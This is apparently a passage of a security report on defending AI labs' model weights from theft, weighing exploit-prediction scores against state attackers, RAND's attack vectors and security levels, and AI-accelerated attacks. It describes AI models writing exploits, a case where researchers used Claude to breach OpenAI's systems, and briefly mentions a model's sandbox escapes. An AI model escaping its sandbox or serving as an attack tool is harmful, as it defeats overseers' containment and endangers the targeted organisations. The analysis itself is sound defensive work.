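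A lab can't assume that Verizon's percentages apply to it. Exploitation was the first step in 20% of healthcare breaches and 38% of manufacturing breaches, and the report has no chapter on AI labs. Nearly half of all breaches involved ransomware, which criminals use to extort money from many kinds of victim. A thief who wants one lab's weights has more reason than these criminals to keep trying different routes until one works.

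## State-level attackers and the limits of exploitation data

EPSS learns from attacks that sensors detect, and CISA adds a flaw to the KEV list only when it has evidence of exploitation. Both therefore work best against attackers who are easy to notice, such as criminals who try one exploit on thousands of organisations. A state-level attacker (a government's hacking or intelligence service, or a group working for one) may want to break into only one lab, and it has the money and time to do so quietly.

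### How exploitation goes unrecorded

A zero-day usually has no CVE when attackers first use it, so EPSS gives it no score and sensors have no signature for it. This can last for years. In a 2017 RAND study, the median zero-day stayed hidden from outsiders for five years after an exploit developer found it. RAND also cites a case in which Chinese hackers obtained a flaw known to the US National Security Agency and were using it at least four years before its public discovery.

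Some flaws get a CVE too late for a forecast to help. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found KEV flaws that had no EPSS score before CISA listed them, and late CVEs probably explain some of these.

Exploitation of a flaw that already has a CVE can also go unnoticed if attackers use it against only a few organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of running a sensor that recognises the exploit. If attackers try it on *n* organisations, the chance that at least one sensor records an attempt is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is more than 99% for 500 organisations but about 5% for five.

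EPSS counts a flaw with no recorded attempts as unexploited, so what it really estimates is:

P(recorded) = P(exploited) × P(recorded | exploited)

Two flaws might each have a 10% chance of exploitation next month, but criminals would use the first against 500 organisations, while a state would use the second against five. A model that matched the sensor data perfectly would score the first flaw at 9.9% and the second at 0.5%. The developers' tests wouldn't reveal that the second score is too low, because they rely on the same sensors, and more years of data wouldn't correct it.

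The sensors may also miss attacks that require physical proximity, as *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* points out. They may suit some organisations better than others. In 2022 CERT/CC noted that several flaws on the KEV list had low EPSS scores. It suggested that attackers may use different methods against the organisations CISA serves than against the sensor companies' customers, though ordinary prediction errors could also explain the low scores. If the first explanation is right, a lab that attracts the same attackers as a government agency should expect EPSS to miss more of the flaws they exploit.

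Tests against the KEV list have a similar gap because, as Martinuz and Ceravolo note, the date of a listing doesn't show when exploitation began. A score that rises before the listing could still have risen years after a state began using the flaw.

A patient attacker can also deliberately choose flaws with low EPSS scores. Many of these flaws probably have no public exploit code, which deters attackers who can't write an exploit, but a state can write its own. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because an attacker who did this well would be hard to catch.

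RAND thinks a large part of exploitation goes unrecorded. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. These experts have unusual access, but outsiders can't check their claims. The argument from unobserved exploitation is also weak because it can be used to explain away any lack of evidence. It is a good reason to think that EPSS understates the risk from states, but it can't be used to calculate by how much.

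### Who used zero-days in 2025

Google's threat intelligence team publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that it knows attackers have used. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) breaks them down by type of actor, including likely as well as definite attributions:

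| Type of actor | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 |
| Not attributed | 48 |

Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports 15 zero-days attributed to spyware vendors and 12 to states, including seven to China, counting only firm attributions.

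For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state groups. But Clement Lecigne, a Google security engineer, told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks "primarily sell to nation-states", so the change doesn't mean states have lost interest. Vendors and state groups together accounted for 33 of the 42 attributed zero-days.

The vendors mainly attack phones and browsers, so at a lab they mostly threaten employees' devices. State groups concentrate on the edge of the network, and just over half of the zero-day exploitation attributed to them involved security appliances and edge devices such as routers and firewalls. Groups linked to China used at least ten zero-days, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023. North Korean groups went from five to none. These numbers are so small that one year's count for a country is a poor predictor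 of the next year's.

The count of fifteen zero-days is a minimum, though it is small next to the thousands of CVEs that attackers try each month. Google could attribute fewer than half of the 90. Every zero-day in the count now has a patch, so the count leaves out any that attackers are still using in secret. Charrier and colleagues also think their figure of 14 for edge devices is too low, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intrusions. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks used these flaws or how much damage those attacks did.

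Even a clear trend in the count can be hard to interpret. Browsers' share of zero-days has fallen to less than a tenth. Google's researchers credit better browser security, but they also believe attackers have become better at hiding.

States have other sources of zero-days besides their own researchers. RAND puts market prices at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC4 operation with a $10 million budget could buy four of the most expensive. Chinese law requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the product's vendor. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for its own use. RAND argues that monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers may stop an attacker with two zero-days but not one with 50. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible it is to get that many.

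### States also use known flaws

Each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and once the flaw is public, it is much less useful for other operations. An attacker who can get in through a known flaw therefore has little reason to use a zero-day.

*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) examined 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 "advanced persistent threats" (APTs), skilled groups that pursue a target over a long period and often work for states. A follow-up article, *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), reports that more than half of these campaigns exploited no software flaw and relied heavily on spearphishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to the recipient. The 2022 finding that most campaigns used publicly known flaws therefore presumably applies only to those that exploited software. In those campaigns, attackers often used flaws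 that already had a patch, and zero-days were not the norm.

The 2022 study also found that a company that installed only the versions that fix publicly known flaws would make 12% of all possible updates. Its odds of compromise would not differ significantly from those of a company that installed every new version. This is good evidence that a team can skip the other updates without much extra risk from APTs, at least from the campaigns in the data.

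A more recent example is Salt Typhoon, the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who have broken into telecoms companies and other organisations since at least 2021. According to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025), a senior FBI official said they had targeted more than 600 companies in over 80 countries.

In NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known CVEs and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. The advisory lists five exploited CVEs in network equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, the oldest with an identifier from 2018. A team that fixed known exploited flaws first would have put all five near the top of its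 queue once the attacks on them became public.

But the advisory also calls the hackers' initial access methods a "critical information gap", so investigators may have missed zero-days or break-ins that involved no flaw. The hackers often exploited many exposed devices at once, which sensors are good at detecting. They also moved between companies through trusted connections, which have no CVE. A quiet operation against a single lab might look very different.

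The APT studies and the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory probably overstate how much states rely on known flaws, because defenders can recognise a known exploit more easily than a new one. They also describe victims that had left old flaws open. A state that uses a 2018 flaw against a company that never patched it might use a zero-day against one that did. The agencies likewise say that the hackers they describe will probably adapt as their targets add protections.

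Charrier and colleagues report that a growing number of Chinese espionage groups exploit flaws close to the date of public disclosure. They infer that these groups may be developing exploits faster and sharing them more widely. Slow patching of edge devices is therefore dangerous for a lab even before AI speeds up attackers further.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND expects states to use other methods besides exploiting software to steal model weights. Its 2024 report sorts 38 attack vectors into nine categories and scores how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if copying them would take further steps.

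The table below gives the highest score in each category, because an attacker can pick the easiest vector. RAND doesn't discuss where CVE scores apply, so the last column is a judgement based on its descriptions of the vectors.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Can a CVE score help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes, except for zero-days |
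| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Slightly |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Partly |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Rarely |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Partly |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Rarely |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Rarely |
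| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Partly |
| Human intelligence, such as bribes and extortion | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | No |

Stronger attackers have many more options. OC3 attackers score 5 on only two of the 38 vectors, OC4 attackers on nine, and OC5 attackers on 20, including all five human intelligence vectors. A different set of nine vectors scores 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the number as eight, but its table lists nine). Four of these involve physical access, two involve people, and none consists of exploiting a published software flaw. A lab that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore all nine.

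Within the first category, the gap between weak and strong attackers depends on the kind of flaw. Attacks on software its owner hasn't updated score 3 even for amateurs and 5 for the top two classes. Access to zero-days at scale scores 1 for amateurs and 5 for OC5.

All these scores are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people and describes each score as a rough centre of opinion. The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, and more about software and passwords than about spies, suppliers and buildings. The table is therefore least certain where exploitation data are also missing. It also assumes that the target is an average technology company with basic security, so a well-defended lab should be harder to attack than the scores suggest. But RAND gives several reasons it could be underestimating the threat, including attack vectors that security experts don't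 yet know about.

### Where CVE scores stop helping

CVE scores are most useful for the first category, but only for published flaws. These account for two of its four vectors: flaws with a patch that the software's owner hasn't installed, and public flaws with no complete fix. When there is no complete fix, a lab can still use the scores to decide which machines to isolate first.

In three other categories, scores help with part of the problem. Known flaws in login systems, machine-learning software and suppliers' products can have CVEs. But if an attacker secretly alters a supplier's software, the change has no CVE until someone discovers it, and defenders can't infer anything about it from a low score for the supplier's other flaws. States have shown an interest in suppliers' code. In a 2025 campaign that Charrier and colleagues attribute to Chinese espionage, hackers targeted technology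 companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. The researchers warn that attackers could use it to find new flaws in those companies' products, which would put customers at risk too.

Scores offer almost no help against insiders, intruders in the building or a forgotten extra copy of the weights. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' later study of how to protect research ideas, workshop participants consistently named human intelligence (spying through people) as their greatest concern. That result applies less directly to weights, because an employee can reveal an idea in conversation, while stealing weights requires copying terabytes of data. A bribed employee with the right access could still help a thief do that.

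Some public reports suggest that spies are trying these routes at AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into state espionage against large technology companies and mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that people have sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to try. It also warns that state-backed actors could pressure existing staff. Placing a candidate inside the company is one of the nine vectors that RAND considers infeasible below OC4. The fake applications resemble this vector, but the applicants may have other motives, such as a salary, and the filing gives no evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way.

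### What prediction can do against a state

Predicting exploitation is still useful against states, though it covers only part of what they do. EPSS and the KEV list can help a lab close the known flaws that states demonstrably use. Closing these flaws is worthwhile even if the attacker has better options, because it forces the attacker to use a zero-day, risk an agent or try something slower.

Closing one route to the weights has limited benefit if others stay open. Suppose a state has three independent routes, each with a 70% chance of success. If it tries all three, the chance that at least one works is 97%. Fully closing one route lowers this only to 91%. These numbers are invented, but RAND makes the same general point that extra spending on one category doesn't compensate for gaps in another.

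Nobody can yet say how much of the threat from states exploit prediction covers. The main tests of EPSS don't separate states from other attackers, and no public dataset covers state attacks on AI labs. The counts of campaigns and zero-days include only detected attacks on other victims. States very likely use more zero-days than Google has counted, since nobody can count the ones that remain secret. It is less certain that a state would use them against a lab that had fixed its known flaws. That depends on how much the state wants the weights and whether it has an easier way to get them, such as a cooperative employee.

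A high EPSS score or a KEV listing is a good reason for a lab to fix a flaw quickly, but a low score is weak evidence of safety on a machine close to the weights. The score would be low whether states were ignoring the flaw or using it quietly. On those machines, it makes more sense to rank fixes by how much closer each flaw would bring an attacker to the weights.

It also makes sense to reduce the attack surface, meaning everything on a system that an attacker can reach. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that against a persistent attacker, the whole attack surface counts as a vulnerability and any particular bug is "just a detail". If a lab removes a service that its weights server doesn't need, it also removes that service's flaws, both published and undiscovered.

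## AI-accelerated attackers: more flaws, faster exploits

AI models can now find flaws, write exploits and carry out much of an attack with little help. Labs could therefore have more flaws to rank, less time to fix each one, and more people able to attack them. Methods such as EPSS learn from past attacks, so their predictions could become less accurate if AI changes which flaws are easy to exploit.

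### Twice as many flaws

The number of published CVEs more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German news site about AI, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing".

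FIRST didn't expect this. Computer Weekly reported that FIRST's median forecast for 2026 was around 59,000 CVEs. According to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June and found that the rate of exploitability had stayed flat as the total rose. The actual total probably passed 66,000 in September, since the website Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year.

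In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) examined two organisations that had sharply increased the number of CVEs they registered. GitHub registered 4,313 from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it gave CVE identifiers to flaws it had already published under its own numbering. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin forecast that the two would publish another 10,800 CVEs by the end of the year, of which only 69 would be "actionable", meaning that they were on the KEV list or had an EPSS score above 10%.

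That was a good reason not to panic in May, but it is weaker evidence about the autumn. The total at the end of April was 20,293, about 2% more than a third of FIRST's February forecast for the year. (Gamblin compared it with a lower forecast and found a 46% overshoot.) Most of the surge came later and, if Bressers is right, mostly from AI. Gamblin also used EPSS and the KEV list to decide which flaws matter, so the analysis couldn't have shown that either had started to miss dangerous ones.

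Later counts show exploited flaws increasing, though more slowly than published ones. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Cisco's threat intelligence unit found published flaws had risen 105% in a year and additions to the KEV list 37%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Record, that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, up from about 100 in a normal month before June, but Hinton reports that attackers had exploited only one of them.

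VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the exploited share at about 1.4%. This is the number of flaws VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited flaws in a given period, divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. The added flaws can be of any age, so the share isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a newly published flaw. The share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Zero Day Clock never divides the two counts, because more organisations can now register CVEs, which increases the number published but not the number exploited. Even if the share stays at 1.4%, if the number of published CVEs doubles, so does the number of flaws that need urgent attention.

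For a team that ranks by severity, the surge mostly adds work. The rule "CVSS 7.0 or above" used to select about half of all CVEs, and at that rate it would select 50,000 out of 100,000. Trend Micro (2026) found that the share of critical flaws roughly halved as the total grew, so the number selected by a critical-only rule would have grown much less.

Prediction is less affected, but it also becomes less efficient as unexploited flaws accumulate. If the number of unexploited flaws doubles and a model distinguishes them from exploited ones exactly as well as before, the number of unnecessary fixes also doubles. Version 4 of EPSS, which had 47% efficiency in its developers' test, would then fall to about 30%. The drop would be smaller if most of the new flaws are easy to dismiss, as Gamblin's figures suggest for the spring.

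### How fast exploits arrive

Published measures of "time to exploit" differ widely. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future said the average was 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 in 2025. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

Both could be right, because the term has no standard definition. The result depends on the starting date. For Copy Fail, CISA confirmed attacks 30 days after the patch entered the main Linux code, nine days after the flaw got its CVE, and two days after public disclosure. The result also depends on which flaws are included. VulnCheck measures from CVE publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation, and includes flaws of any age. Leslie's figure came without a definition, but it can't include many old flaws. If attackers first exploited one flaw in a hundred after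 three years, that flaw alone would add 11 days to the average.

Every such measure also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, so none of them gives the time a team has to fix a typical flaw. VulnCheck's breakdown of the 495 flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2026 is more useful than a single number:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
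|---|---|---|
| None (exploited on or before the day of publication) | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

These data don't clearly show that attackers are getting faster in general. The median fell by a third, but so many new CVEs appeared that exploited flaws would tend to be younger even if attackers took just as long to exploit each one. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. About 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication, which VulnCheck describes as in line with 2024 and 2025.

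Some attacks are very fast. On 8 November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of CVEs in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program, and put decoy copies of the program online. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over the next 23 days. On 4 December none of the eight was on CISA's KEV list.

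Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to attackers quickly turning selected known flaws into working exploits than to a surge in zero-days. They say attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and disclosure notices than to look for new flaws. If so, each patch helps attackers target anyone who hasn't yet installed it.

A daily score helps little in that situation, because the links and exploit code that raise it take time to appear. When an exploit follows the patch within hours, a team that waits for a high score will usually act too late. VulnCheck's breakdown gives a rough idea of how often this matters. For 23% of the exploited flaws, no score based on a published CVE could have come in time. For another 15%, the team would have been racing the attackers, and for the remaining 61%, it had more than a month.

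So the score keeps much of its value for older flaws, and even a slow team benefits from using it. An organisation that fixed every flaw 43 days after publication, the median repair time Verizon reported for KEV flaws, would still have been ahead of the first known attack on more than half of VulnCheck's list. For new flaws on machines that outsiders can reach, a lab would do better to decide in advance which machines get every security update immediately, regardless of score, and accept that an update will sometimes break something.

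### Who can attack

The ExploitGym benchmark tests whether AI agents can exploit 898 flaws from real software, including the Linux kernel. According to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded on 157 (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and every other model on fewer than 15. Techzine reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

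These tests took place under controlled conditions, and the best model succeeded on only 17% of the flaws. But newer models are better. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model improved at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, combines test results into an index of models' ability to develop exploits. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend on that index.

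Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to these abilities, but attackers may soon get them from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI cites an estimate that one open model, GLM 5.2, was about as capable at hacking as Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners got in April 2026, open models would match it by about November. They could take longer because Mythos was such a large improvement over earlier models.

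Attackers already get a lot of help from weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked multiple victims. Anthropic says these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In one intrusion, the attacker went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

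Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in these cyber operations. That is some evidence that restrictions and safeguards work, though the company can report only the misuse it detects. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The cases suggest that better exploits are only part of the problem. Anthropic argues that AI has a larger effect on the rest of an attack, such as research, phishing and sorting stolen data. Many of the break-ins began with stolen credentials or deception, which no CVE ranking would prevent. AI also weakens controls that work only because getting past them is tedious.

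Researchers have already carried out a break-in of this kind at a frontier lab. In September 2026 the security company Hacktron described how three of its staff had used Claude to get into OpenAI's systems. *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (CBS News, 2026) reports their claim that it took less than 72 hours. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found a flaw in software that OpenAI's public support forum relied on, but couldn't produce a reliable exploit. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers used it to produce a working exploit overnight. They combined this with a second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, to reach an internal code repository. They proposed a harmless change to prove they had access and avoided looking at sensitive material.

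OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid a $6,500 bounty. Bradbury reports access to source code, not to model weights, but the work took three people a few days, far less than the ten professionals and several months of RAND's OC3. Public scores would have helped little, because the forum flaw was newly discovered and a flaw in a company's own login system normally gets no CVE. A ranking based on what each machine stores might also have put a support forum near the bottom, although its connection to employees' accounts made it a route into the company.

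### Does past exploitation still predict?

If AI reduced the effort needed to exploit every flaw by the same proportion, EPSS's probabilities would be too low but its ranking would still be right. The ranking goes wrong only if AI helps more with some flaws than with others. Hacktron's case shows how that could happen. The forum flaw was very hard to exploit before Opus 5 came out and took one night to exploit afterward, though the flaw itself hadn't changed.

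A stable exploited share doesn't rule out such a shift. In this invented example, attackers stop depending so much on public exploit code because AI can write exploits for them:

| | Flaws | Exploited before | Exploited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| No public exploit code | 9,000 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 140 (1.4%) | 140 (1.4%) |

A team that fixes the 1,000 flaws with public exploit code catches 71% of the exploited flaws before the change and 43% after it. The exploited share is 1.4% in both cases.

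There is some evidence against a large shift so far. VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, which it notes is close to the overall rate. But with only 14 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%, and many of the flaws are so new that attackers may not have exploited them yet. The close match is also partly luck, because the 1.3% is a share of one fixed group, while the overall rate is a ratio of flaws listed as exploited to flaws published. Most importantly, the test covers flaws that defenders found with AI, so it doesn't show which flaws attackers choose when they have AI to write the exploits.

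Attackers also seem to be choosing familiar targets. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were in website-management software. That share was larger than usual, but the category has long ranked near the top. Attackers also continued to exploit routers, firewalls and similar devices. A model trained on data from earlier years should still do well on all of these. However, VulnCheck also found 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including tools for building models and distributing computing work, and says such flaws are increasing. This matters to AI labs because they are more likely than most companies to run this kind of software.

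Google's researchers see more of a change, saying AI is already altering the types of flaws people discover and how risky those flaws typically are. That could make a model that relies on past patterns less accurate, but retraining can correct for it once sensors have recorded enough new attacks. The correction will be slow or incomplete for attacks the sensors rarely record.

Published exploit code, one of EPSS's most important inputs, is also getting noisier. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-publicised flaws, and that many GitHub projects that claim to contain an exploit contain no exploit code. Version 5 of EPSS sorts published code before using it, which should help, but not when attackers use AI to write a working exploit and keep it private.

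On balance, the evidence supports continuing to use exploit prediction for most of a lab's machines, as Anthropic advises. Only a small minority of flaws are exploited, and most detected attacks still follow old patterns. But a low score is based on what attackers could do when the data were collected, so it can become out of date when a better model is released. For the few machines closest to the weights, a lab could recheck important flaws after each major model release by having the new model try to exploit them on isolated copies of those machines.

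### Flaws with no patch to rank

AI is also finding flaws much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, lets selected companies and open-source developers use Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, reports flaws to the maintainers, and keeps a public ledger of its findings.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a VulnCheck review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes were recorded after early September, while total findings grew by almost 12,000 to 37,966, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

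Anthropic's own figures are less bleak. On its dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) says that maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has reported, though that is still only 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism depended on a misreading. The total of 37,966 is also a poor baseline for measuring fixes, because it counts candidate flaws, most of which no outside expert has reviewed. Security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they did review.

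People are the bottleneck at every stage. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and it has confirmed many more than it has had time to report. It therefore sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without independent review, which leaves maintainers to identify the false alarms. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity.

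A lab that uses the affected software can't rank most of these flaws, because they have no CVE. Anthropic counts 733 public identifiers across all its findings, only 230 of them CVEs, so at least 4,300 of the reported flaws have no public identifier. Until the details are public, the lab doesn't know which project is affected.

Secrecy protects the lab only if attackers don't find the same flaws. VulnCheck argues that attackers are more likely to find a flaw the longer it goes unfixed, and notes that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. The argument is sound, but the duplicates are weak evidence for it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's other findings, not someone else's, so the ledger doesn't show how often other people, including attackers, find the same flaws.

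In response to the risk, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. This puts pressure on maintainers, and users learn about dangerous flaws sooner, but a flaw is also more likely to become public before a patch exists. Such a flaw wouldn't yet qualify for the KEV list, so a lab would have to decide for itself whether to isolate the software, switch it off or write its own fix.

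Labs that develop the strongest models have an advantage because they can search the software they depend on for flaws before anyone else does. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it says support much of its own infrastructure. It can protect its own machines against a flaw while the maintainers are still working on a patch. A lab without access to a comparable model may not learn of the flaw until the disclosure period ends, when attackers can read the same notice.

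## Ranking protections by the attacker they stop

EPSS, the KEV list and CVSS all start from a list of flaws. A lab can instead start from an attacker it wants to stop and list the protections it lacks against that attacker. That list becomes its queue of fixes. A problem doesn't need a CVE to enter the queue, so the lab can rank an unpatched server alongside the problem of too many people having access to the weights. RAND's five security levels are the main public version of this approach for AI labs.

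### How RAND built the levels

Each level combines a goal with a benchmark. The goal of SL2, for example, is a system that can likely stop most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. The benchmark lists the measures that RAND considers the minimum for reaching that goal. A lab could complete the list and still miss the goal, either because the list is wrong or because the lab implemented it badly.

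RAND first assigned measures to levels using its feasibility scores for the 38 attack vectors, where 1 means at most a 20% chance of success. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Planting a spy among a lab's job candidates scores 1 for every attacker class up to OC3, so this rule places measures aimed only at planted candidates at SL4 or higher. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of discussion with experts, partly to ensure that a single failed control wouldn't expose the weights.

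| Level | Attacker | Protecting the weights | People and premises | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stay inside the company, encrypted where practical | Basic security training for new staff | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers | Guarded data centres | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines; staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Insider threat programme | 2 |
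| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing | Integrity tests for employees; vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Supervised access for everyone | 8 |

Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of a chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it.

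Each benchmark from SL2 upwards includes everything in the levels below it. Software updates, for instance, should be "moderately frequent" at SL1, "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3. Under the same heading, SL4 adds only a smaller attack surface, and SL5 adds nothing. CVE rankings therefore help with one recurring item on a long list of measures, and most of the extra protection above SL3 comes from other items.

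The assumptions about the attacker also change at each level. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the lab has to assume that an attacker may already be an employee, have a zero-day, or know the system better than its developers do. At SL4, the lab no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points.

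Suppose, for illustration, that each layer of protection stops an intruder half the time. Two layers would then let through 25% of attempts, four about 6%, and eight 0.4%. This calculation works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator account can switch off all eight, an intruder only has to steal that account.

### Where to begin

RAND generally recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. It also names eight urgent priorities. Besides centralising the weights, reducing the number of people with access and running insider threat programmes, RAND tells labs to:

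- write a security plan focused on theft of the weights
- harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside "red teams", who attack the lab's systems as a realistic intruder would
- use confidential computing

RAND thought in 2024 that labs could complete most of these eight measures within about a year, and that confidential computing would be the hardest. Most of the eight correspond to measures in SL2 and SL3, but confidential computing comes from SL4. RAND evidently departed from its own order because experts overwhelmingly considered confidential computing valuable.

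The eight priorities are not ranked. There is a good case for centralising the weights first, because RAND describes it as a prerequisite for many other forms of control. A lab can't limit who reads the weights, or monitor how much data leaves the machines that store them, until it knows which machines those are.

### Judgement instead of measurement

Nevo and colleagues call the benchmarks preliminary and say they only "roughly" achieve each level. RAND expects to correct the benchmarks over time and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It had no formula for turning expert opinion into the final lists. It tried to account for all the feedback and looked for reasonable compromises when experts disagreed.

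The 32 interviews were a primary source for the benchmarks. Fourteen interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, and four more used to. They presumably know what is practical in a lab, but the current staff would also have to deal with the drawbacks of whatever they recommended. Only two interviewees specialized in insider threats, though the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

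Experts strongly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed somewhat about the details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab limits access to roughly the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or infeasible.

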